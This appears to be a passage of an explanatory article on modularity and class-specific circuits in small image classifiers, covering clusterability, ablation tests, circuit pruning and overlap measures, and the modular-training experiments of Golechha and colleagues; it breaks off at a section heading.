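# Modularity and class-specific circuits in image classifiers

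## Clusters, circuits and labels in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a fixed list. These names are called labels, or classes, and might be "ship" and "truck" or the digits 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels that people gave to example pictures. Nobody writes rules for telling a ship from a truck, and the finished numbers come with no explanation of what any one of them is for.

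One proposal for making such a network easier to understand is to divide it into clusters, which are groups of neurons (the network's basic units) with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Some researchers look for clusters in existing networks, and others change the training so that clusters form. How much this helps depends on what the clusters do. A cluster that mattered only for ships would be much more convenient to study than one that contributed a little to every label.

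### One picture, ten scores

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examines a small network that sorts colour photographs into ten labels. It is a convolutional network, the design that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, when, as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) teach in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a different design called the transformer began to take over. The network is tiny by current standards, so researchers can follow every step and rerun every test with little computing power.

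The network receives each photograph as 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its 32 × 32 pixels.

The first stage applies sixteen filters. A filter is a small grid of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each filter here covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. The program lays the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats this. The result is a map of 32 by 32 entries, which are high wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The filter keeps the same 27 weights at every position. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford course notes, explains that if a horizontal edge is worth detecting in one part of a picture, it is probably worth detecting in the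 others.

Each entry in such a map is the output of one neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A layer is a set of neurons that process the output of the previous stage in parallel.

Each of the sixteen maps then shrinks to 16 by 16 entries. The usual method is pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block and needs no weights. The next two layers have 64 neurons each and are fully connected, which means that every neuron takes in every number from the stage before. Researchers call these neurons hidden because their outputs are neither the picture nor the answer. The final layer has ten output neurons, one for each label, and each turns the 64 numbers from the second hidden layer into a score. The network's answer is the label with the highest score.

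| Stage | Numbers passed on | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3,072 | none |
| 16 filters | 16,384 | 432 |
| Pooling | 4,096 | none |
| 64 hidden neurons | 64 | 262,144 |
| 64 hidden neurons | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10 output neurons | 10 | 640 |

The weights in the table add up to 267,312, slightly fewer than the 271,424 that Golechha and colleagues state for their network. By either count, about 97 or 98 percent of the weights are in the layer that takes in the pooled maps. The size of any part of this network, as a share of all its weights, therefore depends mostly on how many of that layer's weights it includes.

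Training begins with random weights. The procedure runs a batch of pictures through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the scores slightly better. It repeats this many thousands of times. It never assigns a role to any neuron. If a group of hidden neurons ends up mattering mainly for ships, that is a by-product of these adjustments, and researchers can discover it only by testing.

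### The pictures: CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The photographs in this example come from CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 60,000 pictures, 6,000 for each of ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 and keep 10,000 for testing. The test set has exactly 1,000 pictures per label, so accuracy for "ship" alone is measured on 1,000 pictures.

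The labels are mutually exclusive by design. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. But images with different labels can still share features. Automobiles and trucks both have wheels, cats and dogs both have fur, and ships and airplanes often appear against a lot of blue. It would be sensible for a network to detect wheels once and use the result for both automobiles and trucks, which gives some initial reason to doubt that it would have an entirely separate set of neurons for each of the ten labels.

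MNIST, the older and easier collection, has 60,000 grey images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. According to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, half of the digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. A classifier with no hidden neurons gets only 12 percent of the test digits wrong, and convolutional networks got below 1 percent long ago. Golechha and colleagues leave out the filters for MNIST and feed the 784 pixel values directly into two layers of 64 neurons.

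### Circuits

The idea of reading a network piece by piece owes a lot to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined a much larger image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and others to dog heads or cars. More surprisingly, the weights between these neurons could be understood too. A car neuron in one of the middle layers takes input from window detectors at the top of its patch of the picture and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The network detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed into neurons that respond to either direction.

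In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues use the word "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that link them, and they explain how each circuit works. Studies of classifiers often use the word for a subset of the network's weights that is enough to recognize a particular label. A program can find this second kind of circuit by deleting weights and checking the accuracy, without anyone understanding what the neurons do.

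Still, both reflect much the same hope that, although a whole network is too complicated to explain precisely, a small part might not be. Olah and colleagues point out that claims about circuits can be refuted, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They suggest that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about the whole network down into statements about its circuits.

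The same essay describes a serious obstacle, which is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can consider one at a time. The car neuron shows how this happens. Its signal spreads in the next layer over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, rather than going to a new neuron just for cars. So a circuit for cars and a circuit for dogs can run through the same neurons even though cars and dogs have very little in common.

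Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, hope that a network will be easier for engineers to interpret once they can partition it into meaningful clusters. If very few weights connect the clusters, a researcher can study one and mostly ignore the rest. Golechha and colleagues say this approach is feasible only if the parts interact minimally. Weak interaction makes it possible to study a cluster alone, but showing that its contents are meaningful takes separate evidence.

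### Few connections, or different jobs

"Modular" has two meanings here. A network is structurally modular if it divides into parts with few or weak connections between them, and functionally modular if different parts do different jobs. Researchers can check for structural modularity by looking at the weights alone, but to check for functional modularity they have to run the network, usually with some part of it switched off.

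Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. If a model averages the scores of two identical copies of a classifier with no connections between them, the copies are completely separate in structure but do the same work. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) makes a similar point about real designs, in which separate modules can hold redundant or tangled information. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports that two sub-networks took on different functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse, and that a moderate number of connections was enough to entangle them.

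*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) holds that functional modularity requires structural modularity, but this follows largely from its definition, under which functional modularity arises when each structurally separate part takes on a sub-task. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, instead define functional modularity by selective damage, so that two functions are separate if one can disable either of them and spare the other. In one type of network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they compared a task that calls for a response opposite to a stimulus with a task that calls for picking the stronger of two stimuli. Removing individual neurons gave no selective damage, a score of 0.00 on their index. Removing suitable mixtures of neurons gave 0.47, so the two functions were separable. These were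 not image classifiers, but the result suggests that even if a search finds no group of neurons that specializes in ships, some mixture of neurons might.

Part of a network can specialise in a task that doesn't correspond to any one label. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had its first two layers split into two unconnected branches so that it could train on two processors. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that black-and-white edge filters formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other, and that retraining the network produces the same split. They also found all 30 curve-related features from one layer of InceptionV1 in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Both networks show functional modularity. But a colour detector is presumably useful for recognising both frogs and ships, so a test that only measured which labels each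 branch serves could easily miss this modularity.

### Three separate claims

Reports of modular classifiers tend to run together three claims about labels:

- **Different labels.** Each cluster matters more for some labels than for others.
- **No shared parts.** The circuits for different labels have no weights in common.
- **Smaller circuits.** Each label's circuit takes up less of the network than it would in an ordinary network of the same shape.

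A network's division into clusters and the circuits it uses for each label are separate properties, as a small imagined network shows. Suppose it has two labels, "ship" and "truck", and twelve hidden neurons, each with the same number of weights. Neurons 1 to 6 form the left cluster and 7 to 12 the right cluster. Suppose also that an ordinary network of this shape needs six neurons for each label.

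| The only claim that holds | Circuit for "ship" | Circuit for "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 1, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| No shared parts | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6, 10, 11, 12 |
| Smaller circuits | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |

In the top row, the left cluster contains five of the six neurons for "ship" and only one of the neurons for "truck", so the clusters favour different labels. Yet the two circuits share neurons 1 and 7, and they are no smaller than usual. In the middle row, the circuits share no neurons, but each cluster contains half of each circuit, so switching off either cluster would impair classification of both labels about equally.

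In the bottom row, both labels use the same neurons. This could happen if the left cluster detected wheels and water in the left half of the picture, and the right cluster detected them in the right half. Wheels count for "truck" and against "ship", and water does the reverse, so both labels need all four neurons. The circuits have shrunk from six neurons to four, but they overlap completely, and neither cluster is used more for one label than for the other. In this example, the clusters specialize in different halves of the picture rather than in different labels.

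The claims constrain one another in extreme cases. If "ship" used only the left cluster and "truck" only the right, their circuits could not overlap. This reasoning is weaker with ten labels and four clusters, as in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues. Even if each label used only one cluster, at least three labels would have to use the same one, and those three could share all their neurons. Circuit size also matters, because if the ten circuits take up more than a tenth of the network each on average, some of them must share weights.

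In the best-known positive result, Golechha and colleagues at first made all three claims for networks trained to form separate clusters. In July 2025, after a comparison with an ordinary network, they withdrew the claim of extra specialization but kept the one about circuit size. The difference matters for interpretability because if clusters had their own labels, a researcher could study "ship" by examining one cluster. Smaller circuits reduce the amount to examine but don't show where in the network to look.

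## How specialization, overlap and circuit size are measured

The claims about label specialization, circuit overlap and circuit size each need their own measurement, and a fourth must establish that the network has separate clusters. All four measurements can give impressive results for a network with no meaningful modularity or specialization, as small worked examples show.

### Clusterability

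Clusterability is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters. To compute it, Golechha and colleagues assign each neuron on the input side of a layer, and each neuron on the output side, to one of k clusters. The formula is:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all squared weights)

Suppose a layer connects four neurons to four others. Neurons 1 and 2 on each side form one cluster, and neurons 3 and 4 form the other.

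| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| From 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| From 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The eight weights inside the clusters contribute 8 × 9 = 72 and the eight between them contribute 8 × 1 = 8, so C is 72/80, or 0.9.

Whether a value of C is high depends on the number of clusters, k. With k clusters of equal size, 1/k of each neuron's weights connect it to neurons in its own cluster, so random weights give a C of about 1/k. A value of 0.6 is close to chance for two clusters but far above it for four. Unequal clusters raise the chance level. If one of two clusters contained three of the four neurons on each side, 10 of the 16 weights would lie inside clusters, and chance would be 0.625.

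C also depends on how the neurons are divided. In the same layer, grouping neuron 1 with 3 and neuron 2 with 4 gives a C of only 0.5. A real layer has too many possible divisions to try all of them, so a low C can mean that there are no clusters or that the search missed them.

A more awkward problem is that C can change when the network's behaviour does not. If neuron 4 on the input side had its weights reversed, with 3s leading to the other cluster and 1s to its own, C would be 56/80, or 0.70. Doubling all the weights into this neuron from the previous layer and halving the four that lead out of it would double the neuron's output but leave the signal to the next layer unchanged. The network would give the same answers, but C would rise to 54.5/65, or 0.84.

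Researchers also train networks to have a high C. Golechha and colleagues use a clusterability loss, so training minimizes L = L_CE − λC, where L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers and λ sets how much clusterability counts. In principle, training could reduce L partly by rescaling neurons in this way rather than by separating them.

### ON and OFF tests

The OFF test sets the output of every neuron in one cluster to zero, a method called zero-ablation, and then measures accuracy for each label. If accuracy on trucks falls sharply, the cluster is necessary for classifying trucks. The ON test zero-ablates every cluster except one. If accuracy on trucks stays high, the remaining cluster is sufficient for classifying trucks.

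| Truck accuracy with only this cluster | Truck accuracy without this cluster | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The cluster does the whole job, and no other part can |
| High | High | The cluster can do the job, but so can the rest |
| Low | Low | The cluster does part of the job |
| Low | High | The cluster matters little for trucks |

Testing clusters one at a time can understate their importance when they are redundant. Suppose two clusters each contain a wheel detector, and a third has to combine wheels with other evidence. Switching off either wheel detector leaves truck accuracy high, and neither cluster is sufficient alone, so both seem to matter little for trucks. But switching off both would ruin truck accuracy. With four clusters, there are only 14 ways to switch off some but not all of them, so a researcher can test every combination in a small network.

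Another problem with zeroing neurons is that the rest of the network may never have received a zero from them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing twelve selected neurons reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' outputs with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. Their outputs were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The later layers relied on this constant signal, and there was no evidence that it carried information about a particular city.

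Neurons in an image classifier often output zero, so setting a single neuron to zero is less unusual. But in a layer of 64 neurons split into four equal clusters, the ON test keeps one cluster and sets the other 48 neurons to zero at once, which probably never happens with a real picture. If accuracy is then poor, the remaining cluster may lack the necessary information, or the next layer may only be unable to use that information when so many of its inputs are zero.

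Instead of setting a neuron's output to zero, researchers can replace it with the neuron's average output or its output on a different input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer outputs from a different input, because both zeros and averages can put a network in a state that no real input would produce. But zeros worked better on two tiny networks they built to run a known algorithm. It seems safest to run the tests with more than one kind of replacement and see whether the conclusion holds.

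### A network that always answers "ship"

Accuracy per label is the share of a label's pictures that the network classifies correctly. It doesn't measure how often the network gives that label to other pictures. If an ON test damages the network so badly that it labels every picture "ship", the network scores 100 percent on ships, 0 percent on each of the other nine labels, and 10 percent overall on the CIFAR-10 test set. Anyone who looked only at the ship score would wrongly conclude that the remaining cluster is sufficient for recognizing ships.

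A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true label, makes the mistake obvious:

| True label | Answered "ship" | Answered "truck" | Answered anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The other eight | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

Only 1,000 of the 10,000 "ship" answers are correct.

Adding an OFF test does not solve this. Suppose one cluster adds 5 points to the score for "ship" on every picture. The other clusters recognize what the picture shows. If it shows a ship, they subtract 1 point from the ship score. If it doesn't, they subtract 9 points from the ship score and give 2 points to the correct label. All other scores are zero. The intact network is always right, since a ship gets 4 points for "ship", and a truck gets −4 for "ship" and 2 for "truck".

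With only the first cluster switched on, the network always answers "ship", so the ON test gives 100 percent for ships. With only that cluster switched off, a picture of a ship scores −1 for "ship", which is lower than the other labels' scores of 0, so accuracy falls to 0 percent for ships and stays at 100 percent for the other labels. The cluster looks both sufficient and necessary for ships, and for no other label, although its output is the same for every picture. Replacing its outputs with those from other pictures would reveal this, because the network's answers would not change.

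The same weakness affects some published circuit scores. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for 100 labels from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and scored each circuit only on pictures of its own label. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that other researchers had picked because classifiers get them wrong, the full network named 7 percent correctly and the circuits averaged 94 percent.

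Anani and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of misleading features, which may well explain part of it. But a circuit that had lost most of the neurons supporting rival labels would also score very well on this measure, whatever the pictures showed. Counting how often the crocodile circuit outputs "crocodile" for pictures of other things would help distinguish the two explanations.

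### Extracting a circuit by pruning

ON and OFF tests need clusters that someone has already chosen. To find the circuit for a label, a program can instead start with the whole network and delete connections for as long as performance holds. Conmy and colleagues call their version Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC. They developed it for language models, but it is easy to describe for ships:

1. Collect inputs that show the behaviour, such as pictures of ships, and a corrupted partner for each input that lacks whatever triggers it.
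2. Start at the output and take the connections leading into it one at a time. Replace the signal on the connection with the signal it would carry for the corrupted partner.
3. Compare the output probabilities with those of the full network. If the replacement has increased the discrepancy by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the neurons one step further back, and continue until reaching the input.

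ACDC deletes a connection if D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, where G is the full network, H is the network pruned so far, H′ is H without that connection, and τ is the threshold. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' output probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. In a test on the language model GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for the task of completing a range of years with a later year, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

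*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to vision transformers. To make each corrupted partner, software cuts the object out of the photograph and fills the gap with plausible background. This helps with the "always ship" problem because every deleted connection carries the signal for a scene without a ship, so the remaining connections must carry whatever distinguishes the two scenes. If the program replaced deleted signals with zeros and used only ship images, a few connections that always raised the ship score could pass as the complete circuit.

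The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. A thousand deletions that each do slightly less than τ of damage can together do almost 1,000τ. The result can also depend on the order in which the program tries the connections. If two connections carry the same signal, the program deletes the one it tries first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case. They also found that ACDC tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, and that its success varies a lot with the settings.

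### Effective circuit size

The effective circuit size for a label is the number of weights in its circuit divided by the number in the whole network. In a network of 271,424 weights, a circuit of 27,142 has an effective size of 10 percent.

This number means little without the pruning threshold. Consider two imagined networks and the average size of their circuits under different rules for when to stop:

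| Accuracy the circuit may lose | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20% | 25% |
| 5 points | 12% | 12% |
| 10 points | 9% | 6% |

Network A has smaller circuits than network B under a strict threshold but larger ones under a lenient threshold. Comparing the networks fairly requires several thresholds, ideally the whole curve of accuracy against circuit size.

Using the same τ for every label doesn't make the labels comparable either, because it can reduce accuracy much more for one label than for another. Żukowska and colleagues set τ separately for each label so that each circuit kept over 80 percent of the original performance. In one of their networks, these thresholds differed more than fourfold between labels.

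The unit of counting can also change the result. A circuit that contains half the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers contains only a quarter of the weights between them. Anani and colleagues count channels (the outputs of filters), Żukowska and colleagues count connections between large components, and Golechha and colleagues count individual weights, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

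Finally, pruning one connection at a time need not find the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show this with a toy network that has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. Six components feed into an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Its value |
|---|---|
| 1 | y |
| 2 and 3 | x |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
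| 6 | always 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the network always outputs y, which component 1 can produce alone. But a program that removes one component at a time would stop if it had pruned the network down to components 1, 2 and 3, because removing any one of them gives wrong answers. It would have to remove 2 and 3 together. The measured circuit size would therefore be half of the network, although a sixth is enough.

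An effective circuit size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit. If one network's measured circuits are larger than another's, its smallest circuits may also be larger, or the program may have pruned that network less successfully. For small networks, Hadad and colleagues can also calculate a lower limit. In some of their runs, the pruned circuit's size equaled this limit, so the circuit was as small as possible.

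### Overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that at least one of them contains. Suppose the circuit for "ship" has 100 connections, the circuit for "truck" has 40, and they share 20. Together they contain 100 + 40 − 20 = 120 connections, so the Jaccard index is 20/120, or 0.17. The index is this low even though half of the truck circuit lies inside the ship circuit. The intersection over minimum measures that fraction by dividing the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 20/40, or 0.5.

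A difference in size between two circuits limits how high their Jaccard index can be. Even if the ship circuit contained the whole truck circuit, the index would be only 40/100, or 0.4. It helps to report both measures along with the circuit sizes.

Neither overlap measure has a chance level of zero, because two circuits chosen at random also share some connections. If each circuit contains a fraction p of the network's weights, the two share about p² of the network's weights by chance, and their expected Jaccard index is roughly p/(2 − p).

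| Size of each circuit | Jaccard index by chance | Intersection over minimum by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Small circuits look almost disjoint even when they overlap only by chance. Two circuits that each contain 1 percent of the network seem nearly separate at a Jaccard index of 0.05, but that index is about ten times what chance would predict. For two circuits of 60 percent, chance alone would give an index of about 0.43, so that value is not evidence of sharing beyond chance.

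The random circuits also need to have the same number of weights in each layer as the real ones. For example, a network might have one layer of 10,000 weights and another of 100, with circuits that each contain 100 weights from the large layer and 80 from the small one. Each circuit holds 1.8 percent of the network's weights, for which the formula gives a chance index of 0.009. But two random selections of 80 from the same 100 weights share about 64, so drawing at random within each layer gives an index of about 0.22, roughly 25 times the formula's value. This matters for classifiers like the one that Golechha and colleagues study, where one layer has nearly all the weights.

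Two labels that use the same circuit may have a Jaccard index below 1, because the circuits extracted for even a single label can vary. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits per label from the same network, each time with a different sample of 128 pictures. The index between circuits for the same label was only about 0.6 to 0.8, though larger samples gave more consistent circuits. If two ship circuits have an index of 0.7, then an index of 0.65 between "ship" and "truck" is nearly as high as the method can produce, and reporting it as "35 percent different" would be misleading.

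### One circuit or many

Some of the variation between extractions comes from small samples, and some may arise because the network contains several circuits for the same job. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, component 1 alone produces the right output, and so do components 2 and 4 together, although the two circuits share no components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small neural networks where researchers could list every candidate circuit, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error.

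Yavuz looked for this in three larger language models, using two-step questions. For each question, he selected twelve neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This often changed the final answer to the intermediate one. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory.

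A network can have more than one complete circuit for the same label, which is a serious problem for claims about disjoint circuits. If a network has two complete circuits for ships, and pruning keeps one for "ship" and connections from the other for "truck", the measured overlap could be close to zero even though both labels could use the same parts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing only the statistics of the inputs, and not the task, produced structurally different circuits for the same computation. This is called phantom specialization. It could easily arise between labels, because pictures of ships and trucks differ in colour and background as well as in their objects. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* tested its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.

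*Certified Circuits* tries to make extraction more stable. The method starts with 50 images that share a label, deletes each with a probability of 0.6, and extracts a circuit from the rest. It repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often each channel appears. A channel belongs to the certified circuit if, allowing for sampling error, it appears more than 95 percent of the time. If it is absent more than 95 percent of the time, the method certifies that it is outside the circuit. The method abstains on the remaining channels, which in practice also leaves them out.

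A certified decision is mathematically guaranteed not to change if someone adds, removes or swaps up to r pictures. For a deletion probability d and a required level of agreement t, r is log(1.5 − t)/log d, rounded down. The main results for image classifiers use d = 0.6 and t = 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture. With 1,000 pictures per label, Anani and colleagues could raise the limit to 59 and still get more accurate circuits than without certification.

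When they repeated the procedure 40 times with different random deletions, circuits for the same label had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 that Żukowska and colleagues found, because the 50 starting pictures stayed the same here. The guarantee covers only the choice of pictures, not a different pruning rule, a different replacement for deleted signals or a newly trained network. It also doesn't establish that the circuit is the only one. If a base method picked one of two redundant groups at random each time, the vote would split and the certified circuit would contain neither group.

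A circuit can also stop matching the full network on images very close to the ones used to find it. Hadad and colleagues pruned small classifiers the usual way, using batches of images rather than single labels, and then checked mathematically whether each circuit stayed close to the full network under every small change to the pixels. Only 19 percent of the MNIST circuits and 47 percent of the CIFAR-10 circuits passed. Building the check into the pruning raised both figures to 100 percent and made the circuits only slightly larger, but each circuit took about 10 minutes for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, instead of less than a second.

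### Controls

Switching off a quarter of a layer's neurons will reduce accuracy on some labels more than others, even if those neurons have nothing in common. Accuracy may fall more for cats than for ships simply because cats are harder to recognize. The random-group control therefore repeats the test on the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. Because a single random group may be unusual, a researcher can test 100 and check whether the real cluster's effects are more uneven across labels than those of nearly all the random groups.

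Interventions can have a surprisingly large effect even when they don't target a specialized circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intervened on a model's circuits for weapons to make it less likely to match harmless pictures with captions containing dangerous words. This reduced the rate of such errors from 11.7 percent to about 5 percent. The same interventions on an equal number of random connections reduced it to about 9 percent, which is roughly two fifths of the improvement.

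To show that training for separate clusters made a difference, researchers need to compare the network with an ordinary one, because a random-group control cannot show this. The two networks must have the same architecture, training data and, as nearly as possible, accuracy, and researchers must run the same tests on both with the same division into groups. Golechha and colleagues made this kind of comparison in July 2025. Comparisons of circuit size also require the same pruning rule.

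The comparison also needs several training runs of both clustered and ordinary networks, because random starting weights alone can make two networks' circuits differ. Measuring ten labels does not solve this problem, because all ten measurements come from the same pair of networks. If clustering had no effect, a single clustered network would still have a smaller average circuit than a single ordinary one half of the time. The chance that every clustered network has a smaller average circuit than every ordinary one would be 1 in 20 with three runs of each kind, and 1 in 252 with five.

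Cluster numbering is arbitrary, so cluster 1 might favour ships in one run and frogs in the next. Averaging the results for "cluster 1" across runs would then make highly specialized networks look unspecialized. Measuring how uneven the effects are within each run, and then averaging that measure across runs, avoids this problem.

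## Training a classifier to form separate clusters

Golechha and colleagues described their experiment in three texts written over ten months. The first, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), is a short paper presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It describes a way to train a small image classifier so that one of its layers separates into four clusters. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to language models in February. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* replaced the February text in July. It added a comparison with an ordinary network and made one of the main conclusions more modest.

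| Text | How neurons were assigned to clusters | Conclusion about labels |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | By an algorithm, after a little training | Clusters specialize in labels |
| February 2025 | In fixed blocks of equal size | Clusters specialize in labels |
| July 2025 | In fixed blocks of equal size | Clusters specialize no more than in an ordinary network |

### How separable an ordinary network is

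If ordinary training already produced well-separated clusters, there would be no need for a special method. To check this, Golechha and colleagues looked for clusters in a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained in the usual way. They adapted a technique called spectral clustering from *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, so that it groups the neurons on both sides of a layer:

1. Write the layer's weights as a table, with a row for each input neuron and a column for each output neuron.
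2. Divide each entry by the square root of its row total and the square root of its column total. This stops a neuron with large weights everywhere from dominating the result.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which summarizes a table by its strongest patterns. This gives every neuron k coordinates, and neurons with similar connections get similar coordinates.
4. Sort the neurons on each side into k groups of nearby points.

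They also tried filling the table with a measure of how similarly the weights change during training, reasoning that weights that change together probably belong to the same circuit. The resulting clusters were slightly better.

In both versions, the clusterability C was never far above the chance level, which is 1/k for k clusters. With two clusters, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, and it fell as the number of clusters increased.

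A value of 0.6 means that 40 percent of the squared weight runs between the clusters. If the two clusters are equal in size, a typical weight inside a cluster is only about 22 percent larger than a typical weight between them. A researcher who studied only one cluster would miss almost half of that cluster's input.

Even the ordinary network's score of 0.6 may overstate how clustered the network is. The sorting step can produce unequal groups, and a split of 46 and 18 neurons on each side would raise the chance level to about 0.6. An algorithm that searches for clusters will also find faint ones in random weights. A stricter baseline would be the same algorithm's score after the layer's weights are shuffled. Both problems strengthen the case that this network doesn't divide naturally into clusters.

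The 2024 formula for this measure is flawed because it adds up the weights themselves, some of which are negative. The 2025 texts correct this by adding up the squared weights. Suppose a layer has weights of 3 and −3 inside its clusters and two weights of 1 between them. The weights inside the clusters cancel out, so the 2024 formula gives 0/2 = 0, even though the strong connections are all inside. Squaring gives 18/20 = 0.9. Yet the texts report the same value, 0.6, for the ordinary network under both formulas. Either the 2024 code used a better formula than the printed one, or nobody recalculated the figure.

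### Pushing the clusters apart

Ordinary training did not separate the neurons into clusters, so the next step was to change the training so that it would. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* had already described two ways to do this, by adding a term to the loss or by starting from weights that are already clustered. Both produced more clusterable networks with little drop in accuracy.

Golechha and colleagues also used a loss term. In the 2024 version, they trained the network normally for one epoch (one pass through all the training pictures). They then used the clustering algorithm to divide the layer between the two sets of 64 hidden neurons into four clusters, and trained for ten more epochs with the extra term, which they called enmeshment loss. The finished network had a clusterability of 0.99, and they describe its performance as similar to the original's.

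With the later formula, it is possible to work out what the extra term does to each weight. Let S be the sum of all the squared weights in the layer. If a weight w increases slightly, C changes at this rate:

- for a weight inside a cluster, 2w(1 − C)/S
- for a weight between clusters, −2wC/S

Training to raise C pushes weights inside clusters away from zero and weights between clusters towards zero. As C approaches 1, the push on weights inside clusters fades but the push on weights between clusters remains, so late in training the term mostly shrinks the remaining connections between clusters. Shrinking every weight in the layer equally would not change C, because C is a ratio.

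A clusterability of 0.99 is a very strong separation. With four equal clusters, 1,024 of the layer's 4,096 weights are inside clusters and 3,072 are between them. If those 3,072 weights have only 1 percent of the total squared weight, a typical weight between clusters is about a seventeenth the size of a typical weight inside one.

The term's strength depends on the penalty λ, which the July 2025 version gives as 40 in the main text but 20 in the table of settings. This discrepancy probably matters little. Raising C from 0.25, the chance level for four clusters, to 0.99 lowers the loss by 14.8 if λ is 20 and by 29.6 if λ is 40, whereas a network that guesses among ten labels has a cross-entropy loss (the usual penalty for wrong answers) of only 2.3. With either value, separating the clusters is therefore by far the easiest way to reduce the loss early in training. Golechha and colleagues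 also found that their results were stable across various values of λ.

In 2025 they dropped the clustering algorithm because they found that the better starting point it gave made no difference by the end of training. Instead, they divided the neurons arbitrarily into four blocks of equal size, with the first sixteen neurons on each side in one block, the next sixteen in another, and so on. They also usually skipped the initial period of ordinary training, since they found that it made no difference either.

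The researchers assign neurons to blocks before training, when the 64 neurons in a hidden layer have random weights and are interchangeable, so no grouping is better than any other. Spectral clustering, by contrast, is meant to find divisions that the network has formed on its own. Any specialization in the predefined blocks has to develop during training.

### Four small networks that add their scores

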